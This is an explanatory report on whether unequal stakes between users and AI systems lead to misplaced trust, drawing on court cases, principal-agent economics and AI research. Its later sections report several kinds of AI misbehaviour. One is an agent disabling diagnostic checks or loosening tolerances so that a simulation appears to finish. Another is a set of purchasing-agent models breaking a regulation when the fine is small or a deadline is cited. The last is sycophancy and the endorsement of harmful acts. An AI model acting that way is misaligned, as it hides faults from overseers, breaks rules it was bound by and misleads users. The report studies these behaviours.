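# Unequal stakes between people and AI systems, and whether they lead to misplaced trust

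## What unequal stakes are and how misplaced trust is measured

People consult AI systems about law, money and health, let them make purchases and edit files, and turn to them for therapy and company. The stakes are unequal because the person who relies on a system bears the consequences of its errors and the system does not. Economists have long studied how having something to lose affects the care people take when acting for others. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recounts how psychologists and engineers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, at first in aviation, the armed forces, banking and manufacturing. The subject of unequal stakes draws on both lines of research, and it is still an open question whether the inequality leads people to trust AI systems that have not earned it.

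A small Australian case shows the inequality, because a worker who relied on AI was penalised while nothing happened to the AI system. In March 2026 a former Aldi employee brought an unfair dismissal claim before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Claimants need six months' employment, counted up to the day they learn of the dismissal, and he was three days short. According to Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026), he counted in his filings to the later day on which the dismissal took effect. Deputy president Michael Easton, who judged the filings to be clearly AI-generated, wrote to him that the case was hopeless and that he might have to pay Aldi's legal costs. The worker replied with more AI-generated text that repeated the mistake, and conceded the point only at the hearing. Easton ordered him to pay A$1,230, which is unusual because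 each side normally covers its own costs in the tribunal, as HCAMag's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* explains. Easton wrote that the worker was responsible for checking whether he could claim at all.

Reliance of this kind is common. The Commission's executive director told a Senate committee that around 40 to 50% of people in early research reported using AI to make an application, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026). In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). The survey is the company's own and relies on people's memories, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. A loss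 is also weak evidence of misplaced trust, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. Information Age reported that an IT lecturer at Macquarie used AI to win a case against his university's lawyers in the same month as the Aldi ruling.

### The user, the system and the provider

A *stake* is what a party stands to lose or gain from a decision's outcome. *Stake asymmetry* exists when a person relies on another party and bears consequences that the other party does not. In everyday speech, people use "the AI" for two parties they rely on: the system that produces the answer and the provider, which is the company that makes or offers it. A provider can have a stake when its system has none, and two court cases show why it is important to distinguish them.

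In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on this and bought two tickets, but the airline refused him a refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. He also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, since a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. The airline had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and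 fees. If Rivers had accepted the airline's argument, the debt would have fallen on the software, which has no money to pay it.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence against this, the chatbot generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). It held that an AI system has no legal standing to make a binding promise, that the chatbot had not spoken for its provider, and that the provider had taken reasonable care by displaying warnings and using the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy.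 Liang had also shown no actual harm, because the false information had not affected any of his later decisions, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reported. A chatbot can therefore generate an offer that would give a human adviser a stake in being right, without acquiring any stake itself.

So the system had nothing to lose in either dispute. The provider's stake differed, and the courts settled it only after the event. Providers also try to settle it beforehand. The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) reports that their terms usually offer the service "as is" and cap what the company owes. Those terms do not always hold. The same article describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a US federal judge treated a companion chatbot as a product and let wrongful death and negligence claims proceed, without yet deciding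 whether the company was liable. AI agents carry out actions themselves, so losses can be large before anyone notices. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and says users are responsible for such errors.

| Setting | What the user can lose | What the AI system can lose | What the provider can lose |
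|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Money, a legal claim, health, the time in which better advice would have helped | Nothing | Customers; damages if a court finds it careless |
| AI agents | Money sent or spent, files changed or deleted, often before the user can step in | Nothing | Customers; compensation where the law overrides its terms |
| Therapy chatbots | Mental health, months without proper treatment, control over private disclosures | Nothing | Customers; damages, under a stricter duty of care in some courts |
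| Companions | Time, money, and the companion itself if the provider alters or withdraws it | Nothing | Subscribers; damages if claims like *Garcia* succeed |

The stricter duty in the therapy row comes from the Hangzhou court, which held that services for psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards than general chatbots. Even under that duty, the two sides' losses are unequal. Losing one user may barely affect a provider with millions of them, and the provider's incentives depend on many things besides that user's outcome.

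### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea to machines, defining trust in automation as the attitude that the automation will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) gives both definitions and distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, so a user's trust may not match the system's trustworthiness.

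Vulnerability means that the user has a stake and knows it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) makes risk a precondition of trust, meaning that the user sees that a bad outcome is possible and does not want it. Its example is a loan officer who uses an AI credit score, knowing that the score may be wrong and the borrower may default. Read strictly, this definition has the odd implication that someone who thinks a chatbot is infallible does not trust it, because they are not knowingly accepting any risk. Researchers who want to measure trust must therefore first establish that their participants saw a risk.

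These definitions do not mention what the trusted party might lose. The closest concept is benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman list with ability and integrity as the qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Benevolence is the degree to which the other party's motives match one's own, and a shared loss is one reason they might. Benevolence applies poorly to machines. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) that Lee and See replaced the three qualities with performance, process and purpose. "Purpose" there means the reason somebody built the system, so it concerns the provider as well as the machine. Duenser and Douglas likewise describe a "duality of trust", in the technology and in its supplier, and note that a person can use a product with confidence while distrusting the company that sells it.

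*Reliance* is behaviour, such as following advice, handing over a task or not checking the result. Researchers measure trust mostly with questionnaires and sometimes with physiological signals such as skin conductance. They measure reliance by how often people agree with the system, how much they delegate to it and how closely they watch it. Trust and reliance can differ, since an employee who must use a tool at work relies on it whether or not they trust it. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, a person's view of the risk also affects whether they act on their trust, so a higher stake could make people more cautious without changing how much they trust the system. Researchers who recorded only behaviour would then wrongly report that trust had fallen. Kohn and colleagues also complain that newcomers to the field often write their own unvalidated questionnaires and end up measuring a different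 part of the process from the one they intended.

### Calibration, with an adviser that is right 70 times in 100

*Calibration* is how closely trust or reliance matches the system's actual performance. *Overreliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Older work on automation uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same two errors.

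Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user who expects about 70 correct answers has calibrated trust, and one who expects 90 trusts it too much by 20 points. Reliance is harder to judge, because it matters which answers the user follows. Take three users, each of whom gives the opposite answer whenever they reject the advice:

| User | Wrong answers followed (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) | User's final score |
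|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows 70 answers picked at random | 21 | 21 | 58 |
| Follows 70 answers, picked with some skill | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The second user follows the adviser exactly as often as it is right and does worst (the figures in that row are averages). Matching the overall rate does not help someone who cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point about a credit-scoring model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but is correct more often for some groups of applicants. Once an explanation identifies those groups, the user can trust the model for them, although its accuracy has not changed.

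The 30 cases of overreliance in the first user's row do not by themselves show misplaced trust. A user with no knowledge of the subject and no way to check the answers can do no better than follow an adviser that is right 70% of the time, and may know that 30 answers will be wrong. In an experiment, a count of overreliance shows misplaced trust only if the user could have spotted the errors, or if the user overestimated the system's accuracy.

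### Three claims and the difficulty of testing them

"Unequal stakes lead to misplaced trust" is too vague to test, and it contains at least three claims that could each be true or false independently.

One claim is that trust is more often misplaced when the party relied on has nothing to lose. This does not follow from the definitions. If a system with no stake is right 95% of the time, people should expect it to be right 95% of the time, and a user who expects less because it has nothing to lose also makes an error, called underreliance. A wider gap between trust and accuracy for advisers without a stake than for advisers with one would support the claim.

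People may also fail to allow for the missing stake, treating an adviser that loses nothing as they would treat one that shares the loss. Li and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They observe that AI has no emotions and cannot be held accountable for its actions, but that people usually perceive it as a social being and see it as worthy of trust. To test this directly, researchers can tell some participants that the adviser shares their losses and others that it does not, then compare how much the two groups rely on it. Even if the groups do not differ, ignoring the missing stake may be harmless. It does harm if advisers with something to lose really are more accurate and users have no better evidence of accuracy.

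The last claim, that calibration worsens as the user's own stake grows, is the most surprising, because having more at stake is a reason to be more careful. Suppose checking an answer takes $5 worth of time and always reveals an error. If the adviser is wrong 30% of the time, checking is worthwhile once a wrong answer would cost more than about $17. A sensible user with more at stake would therefore check more and overrely less, while still believing that the adviser is right 70% of the time. For the claim to hold, something must interfere with this reasoning, perhaps anxiety or the wish to have somebody else decide.

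Experiments have mostly created risk for the user. Kohn and colleagues list studies in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with a bonus at stake, used a decision aid with a patient's health at risk, or planned convoy routes under threat of a simulated attack. A researcher can raise the bonus and see whether calibration changes. With an AI adviser, though, the researcher can't tell whether a change came from the user's larger stake or from the larger asymmetry. The adviser's stake is always zero, so raising the user's possible loss from $1 to $10 raises the asymmetry by the same amount.

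Let *u* be what the user can lose, *a* what the adviser can lose, and *M* the amount of misplaced trust. If both the user's stake and the asymmetry matter, the simplest model is *M* = *c* + *pu* + *q*(*u* − *a*), where *c* is a constant, *p* is the effect of the user's own stake and *q* is the effect of the asymmetry. If the adviser has nothing to lose, *a* is zero and the model becomes *M* = *c* + (*p* + *q*)*u*. A study of this design can estimate the sum of *p* and *q* but not either one separately, even with more participants or bigger bonuses. It could find that people calibrate worse when they have more to lose, but that would not be evidence that the adviser's lack of a stake contributed.

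Adding a group whose adviser can also lose money solves the problem. For example, one group could stand to lose $1 and a second $10, both with an adviser that loses nothing. A third group could stand to lose $10 with an adviser that stands to lose $9. The second and third groups then have the same personal stake and differ only in the asymmetry, while the first and third have the same $1 asymmetry and differ in their personal stake.

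All three groups also need to see identical advice. Otherwise accuracy could vary with the stake, because an adviser with $9 at risk may take more care than one whose errors cost only other people (economists call this carelessness moral hazard). It is also hard to give an AI adviser something to lose. The experimenter can make the provider pay for wrong answers, but then the company has a stake and the system still has none. Using a human adviser instead would introduce many other differences from a chatbot.

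## How having something to lose makes people careful

An adviser who shares a client's losses has more reason to be careful than one paid a flat fee. Economists study this difference as part of the *principal–agent problem*. The principal is someone who needs a thing done, such as a client or a patient, and the agent is whoever does it for them. This report uses *delegate* instead of "agent" to avoid confusion with AI agents. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the Nobel Prize lecture by Holmström (2016), applies the model to lawyers serving clients, doctors treating patients and chief executives answering to boards. In each case, care takes the delegate time or effort, and the client sees only the result, which also depends on luck. The client therefore can't be sure how careful the delegate was, and the delegate can cut corners in ways that harm the client. Insurers worried about this problem,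 known as moral hazard, long before economists did, because a householder with full cover against theft has less reason to lock the door.

### When care pays for the delegate

Suppose an error would cost the client $10,000. A careless delegate makes the error with probability *p* = 10% and a careful one with probability *q* = 2%. (Here *p* and *q* are probabilities, unlike in the earlier model of misplaced trust.) Taking care costs the delegate *c* = $200 in extra work. It lowers the client's expected loss from $1,000 to $200, so it is worth $800 to the client, who would willingly pay an extra $300 for it. But the client cannot see whether the delegate did the extra work, so the $300 would be paid either way and gives the delegate no reason to take care.

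Now let *s* be the delegate's stake, the amount the delegate loses if the error happens. Carelessness costs the delegate *ps* on average, and care costs *qs* + *c*. A delegate who looks only at their own costs takes care when *qs* + *c* is no more than *ps*, which rearranges to:

*s*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *c*

The delegate will take care only if the stake times the cut in error probability is at least the cost of care. In the example, *s* × 0.08 must reach $200, so the delegate has to bear at least $2,500 of the client's $10,000 loss. With a stake of $2,000, care would save the delegate $160 on average but cost $200, so the delegate would skip it. The client, who bears the other $8,000 of any loss, would then be $640 worse off on average.

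The inequality is a simple case of a constraint in Holmström's model, which requires the contract to leave the delegate at least as well off making the effort the client wants as making any other. The contract must also be worth accepting. A careful delegate still makes the error 2% of the time, so the expected repayment is 2% of $2,500, or $50. Care costs another $200, so the delegate will want at least $250 more for the job. If the client pays that extra $250, still expects to lose $200 to errors, and expects $50 back in repayments, the client's total expected cost is $400, down from $1,000 before.

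If delegates did not mind risk, it would be better to make them bear the whole $10,000 loss. A stake of $2,500 induces only precautions that cost $200 or less. If care cost $500, it would still be worth $800 to the client, but the delegate would need a stake of $6,250 to take it. A delegate who bore the full loss would take every precaution that was worth its cost. But most people do mind risk, and would charge far more than $50 to accept a 2% chance of losing $2,500. Holmström analyses this trade-off in a version of the model where the delegate receives a fixed fee plus a fraction α of the result. The best fraction is α* = 1/(1 + *r*σ²*k*), where *r* measures how much the delegate dislikes risk, σ² how much luck affects the measured result, and *k* how quickly extra effort becomes costly. This fraction lies between zero and one, and shrinks as luck matters more.

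The stake does not always need to grow with the damage. Holmström gives the example of insurance against a break-in, where precautions affect whether the burglar gets in but not how much he takes. The best policy then has a fixed deductible and covers all losses above it, because the size of the loss is no further evidence of the householder's precautions. Under the general rule, which Holmström calls the informativeness principle, extra evidence improves a contract only if it adds information about what the delegate did. A lawyer's notes of the checks she made could meet that test, since they are direct evidence of her care.

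### Future business as a stake

Many delegates never promise to repay anything, but they can lose the client. Suppose a delegate expects $4,000 of future business and loses it only if the client detects an error and traces it to the delegate. If the probability of this is *d*, the effective stake is $4,000 × *d*. For the stake to reach the required $2,500, *d* must be at least 62.5%. A client who notices 80% of errors and traces three-quarters of those to the right person catches only 60%, which is not enough. If the future business were worth less than $2,500, the stake would be too small even if the client detected and traced every error.

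In *Internet Capital*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2004) describes trust as "encapsulated interest". One person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue, and so has a reason of their own to take the first person's interests into account. This does not guarantee good behaviour. Hardin notes that nobody can keep up a vast number of such relationships, and that a big enough prize can outweigh any one of them. He asks who would sell a house in return for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments over twenty years. Reputation extends the idea to strangers. Hardin treats it as a matter of future interests more than past character, since a shop protects its good name for the sake of later sales. An anonymous partner on the internet can disappear, leaving no later sales to protect.

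The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a difficult case for Hardin's account of trustworthiness. A sexist employer wants to keep his female staff only so that he can daydream about them, and he treats them well enough that they stay. He values the relationship and takes some of their interests into account, so he counts as trustworthy, which seems wrong. Similarly, a delegate who wants to keep a client has reason to look after only those interests whose neglect would drive the client away. For example, a pension adviser whose mistakes take twenty years to surface can keep clients until then by being prompt and pleasant.

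### Deterrence, signalling and compensation

Besides deterring carelessness, a stake can signal the delegate's confidence to the client and pay for some of the damage. An arrangement may have one of these effects without the others. A stake deters carelessness as long as the delegate knows about it, even if the client doesn't. It signals confidence only if the client sees it and believes it, and it compensates the client only if the money reaches them.

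Hardin retells the story of John Wanamaker, who advertised that his Philadelphia department store would refund any purchase, no questions asked, when virtually all sellers left the risk to the buyer. Such a promise is persuasive because it costs a bad seller more than a good one. Suppose one adviser makes the $10,000 error in 2% of cases and a less skilled one makes it in 10%, however hard they try. Promising to repay $2,500 for each error costs the better adviser $50 a job on average and the worse one $250. If clients will pay $100 extra for the promise, only the better adviser profits by making it. Clients could then use the promise to tell the two apart, though experiments are needed to establish whether people choose that way.

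| Arrangement | Does it deter carelessness? | Does it signal confidence? | Does it compensate the client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate promises to repay $2,500 | Yes, just enough in the example | Yes, if clients believe the promise | A quarter of the loss |
| State fines the delegate $2,500 | Yes, if every error comes to light | No, because every delegate faces the fine | No |
| Client takes away $4,000 of future business | Only if detection reaches 62.5% | Weakly | No |
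| Insurer covers the delegate in full for a fixed premium | No | No | Yes, up to the policy's limit |

In the last row, the delegate has passed the stake to an insurer. This gives the client the best protection after an error but the least protection against one happening, because the delegate has less reason to be careful. The insurer now faces that moral hazard and will usually want a deductible, so that the delegate still bears part of any loss.

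### Taleb's case for skin in the game

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, turned the sharing of losses into a general moral rule, which he popularised in *Skin in the Game* (2018). In an earlier paper, *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), he and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some harm themselves. Their model is the Code of Hammurabi, from about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder was put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more than the owner or any inspector about the foundations, where bad work is easiest to hide. Taleb and Sandis accept that a financial penalty can replace the literal punishment. They also count reputation as skin in the game for surgeons, whose mistakes are visible, but not for officials whose decisions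 cause harm much later that is hard to trace back to them.

Part of their argument concerns rare disasters, which the simple condition for care leaves out. A delegate who shares in gains but not in losses, and whom clients judge by past results, does best by choosing risks that seldom go wrong, however bad the eventual loss. Suppose a fund manager keeps 10% of each month's gain and loses the job after the first losing month. One strategy gains $1 million in 90% of months and loses $5 million in the rest, for an average gain of $400,000 a month. Another gains $1 million in 99% of months and loses $200 million in the rest, for an average loss of about $1 million a month. The first strategy pays the manager for nine months on average before a loss comes, or $900,000 in total. The second pays for 99 months, or $9.9 million. The manager earns eleven times as much from the strategy that ruins the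 client, so the threat of dismissal is far too small to deter that choice. For years, the client also sees a better record than the first strategy would have produced.

Taleb and Sandis also see exposure to loss as a filter. Bad drivers share the danger they create, so crashes eventually take them off the road. Unskilled forecasters who bet on their own forecasts go bankrupt. The filter can remove people whom deterrence does not affect because they do not know they are careless. But it works only after harm has happened, and a bad driver may kill somebody else before leaving the road.

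A stake can also fail to make a delegate careful because the delegate misjudges the risk. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge this in a footnote on overconfident chief executives, who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. The condition for care depends on how much the delegate believes care reduces the probability of error. If the delegate in the example thought care reduced that probability only from 3% to 2%, the delegate would need a stake of $20,000, twice what the client could lose, for care to seem worthwhile.

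### Stakes that harm the client

A financial adviser on commission has a lot at stake in the sale, but not in how the client fares. Suppose one of two products pays the adviser a commission and is 8 percentage points more likely to cost the client $10,000. Recommending it costs the client $800 on average. An adviser who bears $2,500 of any loss expects to lose $200 by recommending it, so any commission above $200 makes the worse product more profitable to recommend. The commission replaces the cost of care in the inequality, and the adviser would have to bear $6,250 of any loss to offset a $500 commission.

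Holmström describes how branch managers at the American bank Wells Fargo earned bonuses for selling existing customers more products. As the bank raised its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. Teachers faced similar pressure when officials attached rewards to test scores. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. The managers and teachers responded to strong incentives, but the incentives were tied to measures that didn't match what customers or pupils needed. Holmström's remedy is often a weaker incentive. When two tasks compete for the same time and one of them can't be measured, then in his model, neither should earn a bonus.

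Even the threat of paying for errors can lead a delegate to act against the interests of the person they serve. *Defensive medicine* means tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Suppose a scan lowers the chance of a missed diagnosis from 1% to 0.9%, and a missed diagnosis would cost the patient the equivalent of $100,000. The scan is then worth $100 to the patient. If it costs the patient $300 in money and discomfort, the patient is better off without it. But a doctor who would lose $50,000 in a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, and who pays nothing for the scan, gains $50 on average by ordering it. A bigger stake in missed diagnoses would only lead to more scans, because the doctor loses nothing by ordering a needless one.

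### Care without a stake

Taleb and Sandis call their rule "certainly necessary", yet some delegates take care with nothing to lose. A delegate may mind the client's loss for its own sake. If *b* is the weight the delegate gives to the client's loss compared with their own, a delegate with no stake takes care when *b* × $10,000 × 0.08 is at least $200. This requires a *b* of at least 0.25, so a delegate who minds the client's losses a quarter as much as their own needs no further incentive. Habit reduces the effort of taking care. A pharmacist who reads every label twice without thinking hardly notices the effort, so even a weak motive is enough. These individual exceptions don't refute the rule, which Taleb and Sandis propose for a whole society, but they do mean that a delegate with no stake isn't necessarily careless.

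It is harder to establish how often people at work take care without a stake. Holmström notes that most employees are on fixed pay, and that firms guide them through job design and rules more than through bonuses. This is only weak evidence of such care, because employees on fixed pay can still lose their jobs. Hardin accepts that moral commitment and character are credible grounds for trust, but thinks encapsulated interest is far more common. Other philosophers think trust rests mainly on goodwill or integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that people feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when someone they trusted lets them down, because they were counting on that person's goodwill.

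The motive matters most when errors are hard to detect. In the example with $4,000 of future business, a purely self-interested delegate stops taking care once the chance of detection falls below 62.5%. A delegate who acts from duty or goodwill keeps taking care even if nobody would ever find out. Clients often cannot tell which kind they have hired, so they have good reason to ask every delegate for a stake.

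## What an AI system and its provider have to lose

A scientist who hides a fault in a project can lose their job, but if an AI system hides the same fault, the consequences fall on the people who deployed it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*. His main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent can get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic check, but either change could conceal a physical problem that the scientists need to know about. A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but knows that their laboratory may find out.

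A scientist who knows that the laboratory could punish an error takes this into account when choosing, even if the laboratory never punishes anyone. After an AI agent's error, engineers may retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, while the laboratory or the provider bears the loss. DeBardeleben regards these measures as engineering feedback, because the prospect of them did not influence the agent when it acted. He concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and sometimes unfair, and that many AI systems will outperform many people.

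One reply is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that holding its maker responsible is enough. DeBardeleben partly agrees, since liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm. But liability affects an agent's action only through what the company does in advance, such as requiring separate approval for risky changes.

### Predicting a loss and bearing one

An agent can't plan without predicting what its actions will do, so a good agent may well predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault. DeBardeleben points out that it may still choose the looser tolerance if its task rewards finishing the run. Better prediction often makes an agent safer, because the agent can foresee more of the damage its actions would do. But if the agent has the wrong goal, better prediction also helps it find shortcuts whose harm appears only later. To bear a consequence, rather than only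 predict it, the agent would need a future of its own that could go better or worse.

The argument depends on facts about institutions. For example, an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. People can accept the argument whether or not they believe AI systems are conscious. The conclusion would change only if a system had lasting preferences about its own future and people could reliably frustrate them.

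In one experiment, AI purchasing agents took account of fines they would not have to pay themselves. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant and told them to keep costs down. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the researchers stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount the company would save by breaking the rule, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials,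 but these changes are well outside the margin of error.

The company would have paid the fine, so the models had nothing to lose in any version. Gemini's choices followed the company's expected costs, as those of a loyal but unscrupulous employee might. Five other models still complied every time after the researchers mentioned the small fine. Because the stakes were the same for all the models, the difference between them must come from how their developers built and trained them.

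### Training as a substitute for a stake

The condition for care, *s*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *c*, weighs a delegate's stake *s* against *c*, what the delegate gives up by taking care. An AI system gains no free time by skipping a check, so in that sense its *c* is zero. Its *s* is also zero, so both sides of the inequality are zero. Under this condition, the system has no reason to be either careful or careless, and its behaviour depends on what training rewarded.

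Suppose that, during training, a grader awards one point for each answer it accepts and catches half of all errors. As in the earlier example, careless answers are wrong 10% of the time and careful ones 2%. A careless answer then loses 0.05 points on average and a careful one 0.01, so training will favour care even though the grader misses half the errors. But if the grader finds careful answers long-winded or too hesitant and marks them down by more than 0.04 points, training will favour carelessness. In the inequality, that markdown replaces the effort of taking care.

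Unlike deterrence, training can create habits that persist when nobody is watching. DeBardeleben compares *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, to a person's moral formation. A well-trained system would resemble a pharmacist who reads every label twice out of habit.

Deterrence has an advantage in situations that nobody foresaw. An employee who fears dismissal has a reason to look for dangers in an unfamiliar task, whereas a trained habit may not extend to it. Okamoto and her colleagues found such a gap when a user cited an urgent deadline. When the regulation was worded as information and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time, not even those that had always obeyed the plain command. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the twelve models. A human buyer might also give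 in to a deadline, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. Still, it shows that a model's good behaviour under ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it will behave well under pressure.

### The provider's interests

The provider, unlike its system, can lose revenue, damage its reputation and lose lawsuits. Its stake in any one user is small, but its decisions affect all of them at once. Suppose 100,000 users each face the $10,000 error from the earlier example, and a better model would cut the probability of that error from 10% to 2%. The improvement would prevent 8,000 errors and save users $80 million. If 60% of the users who suffer an error trace it to the provider and cancel subscriptions worth $200 each, the improvement would save the provider $960,000. That would pay for a good deal of testing, but it is only 1.2% of what the users would save.

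Lawsuits can increase the provider's stake when a user can prove a loss. Jake Moffatt had ticket receipts to show how much money he had lost by relying on Air Canada's chatbot. Liang lost his lawsuit in Hangzhou partly because he could not show any harm. Users seldom have proof of a loss when they get bad advice about a quarrel or a career, and they may never learn that the advice was bad.

A provider can also gain from something that harms the user. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, calls commercial online services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also working for their owners. He asks whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel pays the AI company, but he raises this as a possibility and doesn't document a case. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, add that each conversation gives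 the provider more data about the user, and that a company may accept losses for a time to make users dependent on its product. These interests, like the financial adviser's commission, give the provider a stake in something other than the user's outcome.

### How training on approval produces flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. It is the best-documented conflict between what pleases users and what helps them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, led the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main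 reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the GPT‑4o update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. It completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The quick withdrawal suggests that a provider's concern for its reputation can protect users from an obvious fault. A milder increase in flattery might have pleased users without alarming anyone, giving the company less reason to withdraw the update.

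*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of response they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each response by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's score and β measures how strongly the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

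Take a user who states a false belief, and suppose that every response either agrees with it or corrects it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections another. If raters prefer the agreeing response in a fraction *w* of comparisons, the standard model of such choices sets the difference between the two scores at ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)). Training therefore changes the odds of agreement as follows:

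odds after = odds before × (*w*/(1 − *w*))^β

For a model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training, this gives:

| Raters prefer the agreeing response in | Agreement after weak training (β = 1) | Agreement after strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of comparisons | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 59% |
| 70% | 50% | 84% |

Training on human judgments can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The same process reduces sycophancy if raters favour corrections. To see how often training might produce sycophancy instead, Shapira and colleagues directly measured what reward models prefer.

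Researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As the researchers generated more responses to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

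Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistaken belief. If they share the belief, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up buttons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract points in training when a response agrees with a false belief. This requires reliably detecting such agreement, which is difficult when a response only implies that the belief is true.

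### The evidence from Cheng and colleagues

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI systems approve of what users do and how this affects people. They gave eleven models 11,587 queries of three types. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. For the second type, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

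The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human baseline in the Reddit comparison is zero because the researchers selected only posts that the forum had condemned. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of human baselines in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the approval of forged signatures and similar acts is harder to explain away.

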